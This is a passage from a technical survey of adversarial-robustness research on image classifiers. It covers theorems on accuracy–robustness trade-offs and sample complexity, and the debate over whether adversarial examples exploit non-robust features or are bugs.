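To pass the novelty test, the work must have taught people something they did not already know and would not have learned as easily in another way. The failure of the smoothness assumption is a good candidate, since random noise had given little hint of it. The general warning that networks get right answers for wrong reasons is a weaker candidate, because the tennis ball example shows the same thing without any perturbation. The strongest evidence would be an explanation, found by studying small perturbations, that correctly predicts something about ordinary networks on ordinary data.

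The test of reach is whether the lessons hold outside the norm ball. Defending the work as a step towards security requires the robustness itself to extend to other attacks, while the scientific claim requires only that the explanations do. Even a finding that robustness stops at the edge of the ball could be informative if it reveals how networks learn. But the finding would have to apply to networks in general, not only to small image classifiers under L-infinity attacks.

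The hardest test to apply is whether researchers would have learned more by working on something else, because it requires a comparison with research that nobody did. The effort has been large. Mangal and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that papers on adversarial robustness would pass 8,000 by 2024. A sceptical forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that the topic spread because a researcher can define the problem in one short equation and work on it without knowing any particular application, and because the results are funny. Convenience doesn't count against a research subject, and Morgan's flies were convenient too, but it makes the number of papers poor evidence of their value. A fairer test would compare what researchers learned from norm-bounded perturbations with what others learned, with similar effort, from distribution shift, natural errors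 or attacks on real systems.

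## What theorems about norm balls say about generalization

The main theorems about norm balls apply to synthetic data or idealized conditions. They offer different explanations of how a classifier can do well on ordinary test images and still fail on images very close to them. The cause may be the data, too few examples or parameters, or the way training works.

### A forced choice between accuracy and robustness

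Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this need not be a defect of the method. They constructed a data distribution on which every method of achieving robustness would also lower standard accuracy.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

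- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is y times a small number η, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

Let d = 900, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1 × y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on this average is therefore more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

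An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can subtract 0.2 × y from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average to −0.1 × y, and the first classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. The classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the attack.

A cleverer combination of features can't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the budget is at least 2η,

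robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error.

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

The 19 comes from counting examples. Of 1,000 positive examples, about 950 have a strong feature of +1, and the attacker can make their weak features look exactly like those of negative examples. Of 1,000 unattacked negatives, about 50 also have a strong feature of +1 by chance, and no classifier can distinguish these from the attacked positives. A classifier that labels them all positive gets 950 attacked examples right and 50 unattacked ones wrong, a ratio of 19 to 1.

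More data would not help, because the bound applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. It assumes that no feature of the input is both fully reliable and hard to change. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training sets were small, especially on MNIST, but that the ordinary classifier overtook the robust one as they added data. This fits their account, since one would expect it if weak features become useful only once there are enough examples to learn them.

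### Are the classes far enough apart?

If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the geometry doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distances between classes in four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

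| Dataset | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, once a handful of duplicate and very noisy images are out of the last two datasets.

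Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the class of the nearest possible example. When an attacker changes a cat image by less than r, the result is still within r of a cat and more than r from every dog, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They concluded that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

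The measurements support this conclusion less than they appear to, because data from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that distribution. In the worked example, two points from opposite classes differ randomly in each of 900 weak features, and at least one of those differences is nearly always large. In a sample of 50,000, the closest opposite pair would be about 3 apart in L-infinity, while a budget of 0.2 requires a separation of only 0.4. A finite sample of noisy, high-dimensional points can look well separated even if the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that extending the result to the whole distribution requires assuming the samples are representative.

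Human vision gives a better reason to doubt that the data force the trade-off. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that people are usually accurate on these tasks and unaffected by small perturbations, so a good robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. The data may therefore still force a trade-off over the last few points of accuracy, but that could hardly explain how far robust models fall short.

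The training results of Yang and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that much of the robustness a network learns on its training images does not generalize to new ones. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 50 points to 44 but did not raise test robust accuracy. With a related training method called TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap from 43 points to 26 and raised test robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

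Even with separated classes, the perfect classifier may be impractical because it depends on the distance to every possible example of each class, which nobody knows. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) also proves that in the worst case, a robust network for separated classes must be exponentially large, though real images may have structure that avoids this.

### How many examples robustness takes

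Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, the two classes are clouds of Gaussian noise, one centred on an unknown list of d numbers, θ, and the other on −θ. A typical entry of θ has size about 1, but the noise in each coordinate can be much larger, up to a constant times the fourth root of d. When d is 10,000, the fourth root is 10.

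A single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but on a new example the noise largely cancels across coordinates while the small contributions from θ add up.

An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. By shifting each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, the attacker exploits a meaningless weight as easily as a meaningful one. The contributions from θ total about d, whereas the attack contributes about ε times d to the power 5/4, which is larger when d is large. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the two totals balance when n is about

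ε² × √d,

leaving out constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that an average of this many examples is enough, and that no learning algorithm of any kind can succeed with fewer than about 1/log d of that number. Below this limit, expected robust accuracy is at most barely above 50%, which is no better than guessing. For a fixed budget, robustness therefore multiplies the required data by roughly √d, or about 55 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

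In this model, a learner with enough examples can be both robust and accurate, whereas under the assumptions of Tsipras and colleagues the two goals conflict even with unlimited data.

The number of extra training examples that robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and rounding each coordinate before classifying undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough again, although linear classifiers without the rounding still need far more. MNIST is close to this case, since most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to an MNIST network, it became almost as robust as the best models of the time against perturbations of up to 0.1. Success on MNIST may therefore come from rounding, which doesn't work on photographs.

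Prach and Lampert proved a more extreme gap. Their examples have d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary lookup table maps these features to the label. The last feature is tiny and has the same sign as the label. A learner can get perfect standard accuracy by reading that sign, but an attacker can set the feature to zero, so a robust learner has to reconstruct the lookup table. For 50,000 training examples, they use 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of these, and the learner can only guess the rest, so average robust accuracy stays below 51%, even though the complete table would give 100%.

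A random lookup table is a worst case because a learner can't infer any entry from the others, whereas pictures of cats resemble one another. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for milder signs of the same problem in real data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 whose predictions are guaranteed not to change under L2 perturbations of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. Each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images classified correctly with that guarantee by about five points. A network they designed for a separate test reached 61.7%. At the same rate, raising that to 90% would take about six more doublings, to some three million images, and the gains eventually taper off.

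Prach and Lampert also found that CIFAR-10 contains something like the tiny feature. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the 512 most variable directions left about 2% of the total variance, yet an ordinary network reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. The 16 most variable directions contain 72% of the variance, but a network using only these classified 43% of test images correctly. When they combined those 16 directions with the low-variance remainder, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy and robust training reached 35%.

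Their tests gave less support to other explanations. The networks could fit the training images robustly, so they had enough capacity for the available data. The architecture that reached 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy could also reach 93.2% standard accuracy with a different training objective, so it wasn't preventing generalization either. Together with the gap that Yang and colleagues measured, these results make a shortage of data a better-supported explanation than a forced trade-off.

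### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related a model's robustness to its size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in input that caused it. If the sign of a model's score determines the class, an attacker must move an image with a score of +1 by at least 1/L to change the predicted class, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

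Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, so that it has memorized some of the noise. Apart from constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit n data points, but a model needs about nd parameters to fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow, where d is the input dimension.

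The proof starts with a single function, fixed before training. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data satisfy isoperimetry, as Gaussian data and points on a high-dimensional sphere do. This implies that any smooth function is almost constant over most of the data. If the labels are coin flips, such a function is very unlikely to have the right value at a given point, and the probability that it fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Having many functions to choose from makes a fit more likely, but a model with p parameters offers only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

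For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million parameters. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the law leaves out constants and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If the effective dimension were 50, the estimate would fall to 2.5 million.

Bubeck and Sellke faced the same difficulty with MNIST and called their comparison "highly speculative". Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The prediction is closer to these results than the roughly 10,000 parameters they give for the classical rule of one parameter per equation, but its range is wide and the effective dimension is partly a guess.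 The law also concerns L2 distance and the fit to the training data, while the experiments measured L-infinity robustness on test images.

A model can also have enough parameters and still not be robust. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites a result by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model is not robust at any size. The factor of d depends on the isoperimetry assumption. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, found that, for general data, about n parameters may be enough.

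The law grew out of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), however large its weights. Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the weights in their proof, and showed that three-layer networks need such a limit. In July 2026, Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for networks built from straight-line pieces. These include ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The earlier proof counted settings of the weights, and there are infinitely many to count if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo counted the resulting functions instead. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along its own plane, and kinks on different planes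 can't cancel, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have only mild kinks.

Shmalo left the exact form, without the logarithm, open for most widths. In November 2026, Peter cited this result and extended the general law to data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided there are enough examples for the size of the model. For one large family of such distributions, the bound was weaker by a factor of √(log d), but a 2026 proof of the KLS conjecture in convex geometry, by Bizeul and colleagues, removes this factor. These advances make the law more general but don't make its estimate for CIFAR-10 more precise.

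### Nearby errors and ordinary errors

Adversarial examples seem paradoxical because a network can classify nearly every image correctly and yet make an error close to nearly every image. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, showed that both can be true in high dimensions.

"Adversarial Spheres" trains a classifier to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. But an attack that moved along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the attack never left the sphere, the correct label was certain without assuming that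 nearby points share a label.

For this dataset, they proved that when any classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. With 1% errors, z is 2.33, so the limit is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000.

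Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. A classifier would have to gather its errors in a cap around one pole to keep them as far as possible from other points. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, where most of the other points are. Networks of three quite different designs all came close to this limit on distance, so they could become more robust on this dataset only by making fewer ordinary errors.

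Real images don't have to behave this way. On MNIST, the spheres paper describes a set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average L2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of only 1.3, so its vulnerability came from where its errors were, not just how many it made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

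Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, but a researcher can choose the distribution of noise around one photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to bring the geometry closer to practice. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image and measured the share μ of noisy copies that a network misclassified. If the network's errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary (a half-space), the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

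distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the distance is 0.23.

The noise is far longer than that, because its length is about σ times the square root of the number of pixel values. At σ = 0.1, the length is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an ImageNet image. A network that misclassifies only 1% of random ImageNet perturbations of length 39 would therefore have an error about 170 times closer to the image. The distances differ so much because almost all of a random perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an adversarial perturbation points directly at it.

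The same formula shows how demanding the usual budgets are. A distance of 0.23 is well inside the L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For the nearest error to be at least 0.5 away, a network with a flat boundary would have to misclassify fewer than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1. In L-infinity, a change of about 1/255 per pixel value is enough to reach an error at L2 distance 0.23 if every value matters equally.

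Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most results for ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks fell close to the prediction, though individual images could differ considerably. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024.

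A related theorem holds for any boundary, but it measures distance from the noisy copies instead of the clean image. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, at least half of them lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five models that Ford and colleagues examined were already close to this limit. The theorem proves that ordinary errors imply nearby errors for noisy copies, while for clean images the link is a well-supported empirical regularity.

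Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks better at handling noise, and training on noise made them somewhat more robust to attacks. Several published defences had only disabled the attacks used to test them. These defences brought no improvement on noisy images, so testing them on noise would have raised suspicion. However, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without handling noise any better.

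### The solutions that gradient descent finds

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach certain kinds of solution, a tendency theorists call its implicit bias. Under common conditions, long training leads towards weights that are small relative to the margin by which they classify the training examples. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi and colleagues (2022) proved that this bias leads some two-layer ReLU networks to non-robust solutions, even when robust networks that fit the same data exist. The result is surprising because small weights might be expected to make a network smooth and robust.

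A simplified calculation suggests why. For 100 training points of equal length at right angles to one another, the smallest weights that let a linear classifier label them all with a fixed margin are proportional to the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label. The boundary then lies only a tenth of a point's length from each point. But the points are 1.4 lengths apart, so a classifier that drew a separate region around each one could keep the boundary about 0.7 lengths away. A ReLU network can get closer to that distance by giving each point its own neuron, but its total weight is smaller when points of the same class share neurons. With shared neurons, an attacker can attack any point along the same direction, the label-weighted sum of the training points.

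Frei and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found a similar effect for data in clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. Gradient descent leads to networks that generalize well but are vulnerable to small L2 perturbations, even though networks that are both accurate and robust exist for the same data. In this setting, the implicit bias of gradient descent causes both the accuracy and the vulnerability.

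"Adversarial Spheres" gives a small experimental parallel. For one simple type of network, the weights that make no errors are known exactly, and training started from such weights. After 1,000 steps the average loss was lower, but an attack could find errors. Ordinary training had led away from a perfect solution because it minimizes average loss rather than the number of errors.

These theorems cover shallow networks and simplified data, such as inputs that are orthogonal to one another, which photographs are not. Other theorists have proved the opposite outcome for data from certain mixtures of Gaussian clusters, where gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, learns robust classifiers. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), which cites that result, examines how fast gradient descent converges and what this means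 for robustness. Speed matters because a bias that appears only after endless training may have little effect on a network trained for a week.

### Which results need the norm ball

The trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues depends heavily on the choice of norm. In the worked example, shifting 900 weak features by 0.2 each has an L-infinity size of only 0.2 but an L2 size of 6. The strong feature changes sign after a shift of just over 1. If the attacker instead has an L2 budget of 1.5, the classifier that uses only the strong feature has a robust accuracy of zero, while the one that averages the weak features keeps about 93%. The strong feature is the robust one under L-infinity and the weak features are under L2, although the data are the same, so calling a feature "robust" without naming the allowed changes means little. The counting argument does not depend on a particular norm and applies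 whenever an attacker can make examples of one class look like rare examples of another.

The result of Schmidt and colleagues depends less on the attacker. Their lower bound needs only one fixed perturbation per class, chosen without looking at the classifier. The same shift could occur by accident, for instance if a change of camera altered every picture in the same way, so the theorem is also about distribution shift. It shows that doing well after a small change in conditions can require far more data than doing well on average. The norm ball made this easy to prove because it defines "small" precisely.

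Bubeck and Sellke's law is about fitting noisy data with smooth functions and involves no attacker. The proof also works for other ways of measuring distance, as long as smooth functions stay nearly constant over most of the data. The implicit-bias theorems are similarly about which solution training reaches, and small L2 perturbations reveal a difference between two networks that both fit the data.

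Ford and colleagues come closest to what defenders of the basic-science view promise, since their formula gives a numerical prediction about ordinary networks on ordinary images. Their measurements also support Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of why networks tolerate random noise better than deliberate changes. The explanation concerns distance and dimension, and it would hold even if no one ever attacked a classifier. But researchers would have had little reason to look for it if they had not first found errors by searching the ball.

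The low-variance patterns that Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10 are likewise a property of the images, with or without an adversary. They carry information about the label in directions that a small perturbation can overwrite. Determining whether ordinary networks rely on such information requires experiments that change what the training data contain.

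## Experiments on non-robust features and the dispute over them

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained networks on images that any person would call mislabelled, and the networks classified many real images correctly. They explain this by proposing that an ordinary attack changes patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label in real images. If they are right, research on small perturbations has revealed something about what networks learn from ordinary data, which its defenders say is its purpose.

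### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data and ρ is a positive number. It is γ-robustly useful, again for a positive number γ, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change:

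E[min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A feature is useful and non-robust if it clearly predicts the label on unmodified images but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

The data that Tsipras and colleagues invented contain both kinds of feature. In the worked example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which falls to 0.7 when an attacker can change each value by up to 0.2. The scaled average of the 900 weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which the same attacker can reduce to −0.95. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness on unmodified data, so it does not favor the strong one.

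### Four altered training sets

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained new networks on each version in the ordinary way and tested them on the unmodified test images.

For the robust set, they recorded an adversarially trained network's activations in the last layer before the output for each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of another training image, picked at random, for 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the resulting image the label of the image whose activations it matched. Because the starting image was random, any feature left over from it should be unrelated to the label, so only the features used by the robust network should remain predictive.

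Ilyas and colleagues built the non-robust set as a control, using the same procedure with an ordinary network, to check that the procedure itself did not create robustness. Its pictures mostly still look like the random images they started from, so their labels seem wrong.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (L2, 0.25) | Robust accuracy (L2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
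| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

A network trained on the robust set thus gained some robustness without ever seeing an attack, though much less than adversarial training gives.

The other two sets consist of adversarial examples. In the random-target set, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class for each image, used PGD to find a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class, and labelled the perturbed image with it. A normal-looking picture of a cat might therefore be labelled "ship". Since the targets are random, what a person sees in an image doesn't predict its label.

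In the deterministic-target set, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". Visible features predict these training labels very well, but a network that learned from them would misclassify real images, calling a cat a deer, for example.

Networks trained on the random-target set classified 63.3% of real test images correctly, and those trained on the deterministic-target set classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. These are harder to compare with guessing because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are kinds of dog.

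As a further check, Ilyas and colleagues made both sets again with perturbations computed for a robust network.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Random-target set | Deterministic-target set, true labels | Deterministic-target set, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it is the next class in the list. When the perturbations came from a robust network, the new network mostly learned the visible content and called cats deer. With perturbations from an ordinary network, it gave the true class far more often than the next one, even though every training picture was labelled with the class after the one it visibly showed.

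### Why the result is about the data

An adversarial example could be an accident of one network. Suppose training has left a network sensitive to a speckled pattern that has nothing to do with ships. An attacker adds the pattern to a picture of a cat, and the network classifies it as a ship. A second network trained on many such pictures, labeled "ship", will learn to associate the pattern with ships. But the pattern is no more common in real pictures of ships than in other pictures, so the second network can only guess on real images.

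The second network did much better than guessing, so at least some of the patterns must be more common in real images of the target class. The patterns came from the first network, but the test images were new to both networks and had their true labels. The finding also held when the second network had a different architecture, so the perturbations were not merely storing the first network's weights. It held again on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected later to check for overfitting to the original one. Accuracy on it was 55% after training on random targets and 44% after training on deterministic ones.

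The result therefore counts against the premise of Mangal and colleagues that adversarial perturbations are meaningless, because the perturbations can be good statistical evidence about the label. People may still reject this evidence as a reason for choosing the label, as they would reject the tennis ball. But it is a regularity in the photographs, and training a network only for accuracy rewards using it.

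The same account explains attack transfer. If the patterns are in the data, two networks trained separately are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that changes them will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the deterministic-target set made with one ResNet-50, a standard image network, and separately measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the perturbations. The trend is only suggestive because it rests on five architectures, but the experiment could have contradicted the prediction.

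### Leakage from robust features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as sceptics, reimplemented the mislabelled-image experiments independently and got them to work. Nakkiran found the effect easy to produce and insensitive to the details of training. (Of the comments not covered here, one by Hendrycks and Gilmer argues for a broader notion of robustness and one by Nakano applies robust networks to artistic style transfer.)

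Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and their four original co-authors (2019) agreed in a joint reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that this can happen, and gave an example. In it, a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. That is far too little to turn a cat into a dog, so the feature is robust. When labels are assigned at random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them, but the attack always moves it 0.1 towards the assigned class. A network can learn from this small, consistent shift and then use the feature to classify real images, where it is ten times stronger.

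To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of real CIFAR-10 images correctly. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, though Goh compared the result with 88%, the figure for Restricted ImageNet. Guessing would achieve 10%, so robust features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. A more complex robust model might extract more. The random-target set that Ilyas and colleagues made with a robust network gave a similar accuracy of 25.2%.

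Ilyas et al. replied that they had designed the deterministic-target set to avoid this problem. In the cat-and-dog example, an attacked cat labeled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9, so the feature strongly predicts the wrong label on real images. Goh's robust features reached only 6.8% accuracy with this set, worse than guessing, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%. The deterministic-target set is therefore much better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

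Some later work still relies on the weaker random-target design. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses it to extend the finding to five collections of medical images, and attributes any accuracy above chance to non-robust features alone. The paper includes neither a deterministic-target version nor a measurement like Goh's, so some of that accuracy could come from leakage.

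### A definition that covers too much

Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), looked for useful but non-robust features in linear models, where one can write them down. For a linear feature, robust usefulness is ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with ε. Goh split the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into separate directions and found none that was both useful and fragile. The fine-grained directions were fragile, but each was nearly useless on its own.

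These parts could form a useful, fragile feature in two ways. Many of the weak directions could be added up, much as the weak features in the Tsipras model add up to a reliable average. Or a useful, robust feature could be mixed with a useless, fragile one. The mixture predicts the label because of the robust feature and is easy to attack because of the fragile one, so it meets the definition even though no fragile pattern in it is informative.

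Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures but pointed out that their experiment rules them out. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless ingredient, leaving the useful one matched to the visible animal. A network trained on deterministic targets would then learn the shifted labels and fail on real images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definitions can express. Goh left finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

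Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data and differs only where no real image lies. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition. This is a fair objection to the formal definition, but it doesn't change the measured accuracies.

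### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main contribution was a new kind of attack. An ordinary attack on a picture of a dog, aimed at the class "plane", might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding such clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack adjusted the picture to push the target network's prediction toward "plane" while keeping the other ten networks' predictions at "dog".

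With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as PGD. But it fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then used both attacks to repeat the deterministic-target experiment.

| Attack | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
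| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

New networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned only the visible content. Some adversarial examples are therefore accidents of one network, and many of these lie near ordinary images. Whether an attacker finds non-robust features or bugs depends on how the attacker searches.

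Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no plausible non-robust feature. Every image is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart under changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost all test images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Memorizing wrong labels had caused the vulnerability, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness.

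Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this and said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that such examples result purely from the dataset. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because attackers could still exploit useful features. They also added Nakkiran's examples to their comparison of transfer and learning. These examples hardly transferred and models learned almost nothing from them, so they lay close to the existing trend.

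Engstrom and colleagues also claimed that networks trained on deterministic targets follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. This held in their own experiment (43.7% against 16.2%). In Nakkiran's table, it held only narrowly for PGD under L2, and under L-infinity the networks followed the visible features more. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for any general claim about which features networks follow more.

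### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the results of both sides of the dispute. On CIFAR-10 they obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones. With attacks like Nakkiran's, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8% respectively, near or below chance.

They then estimated how often an ordinary attack produces each kind. For every successful attack, they ran the original and altered images through four other networks of the same design, measured how much the average answer changed, and divided that change by the typical difference in answers between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the alteration fooled only the attacked network, and a score of 1 means that it changed the other networks' average answer as much as replacing, say, a real cat with a real deer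 typically would.

For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the budget was 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most of the smallest perturbations are thus bugs. At 8/255, the budget most of the literature uses, nearly every attack that PGD finds also affects the other networks, which supports the original account at that budget.

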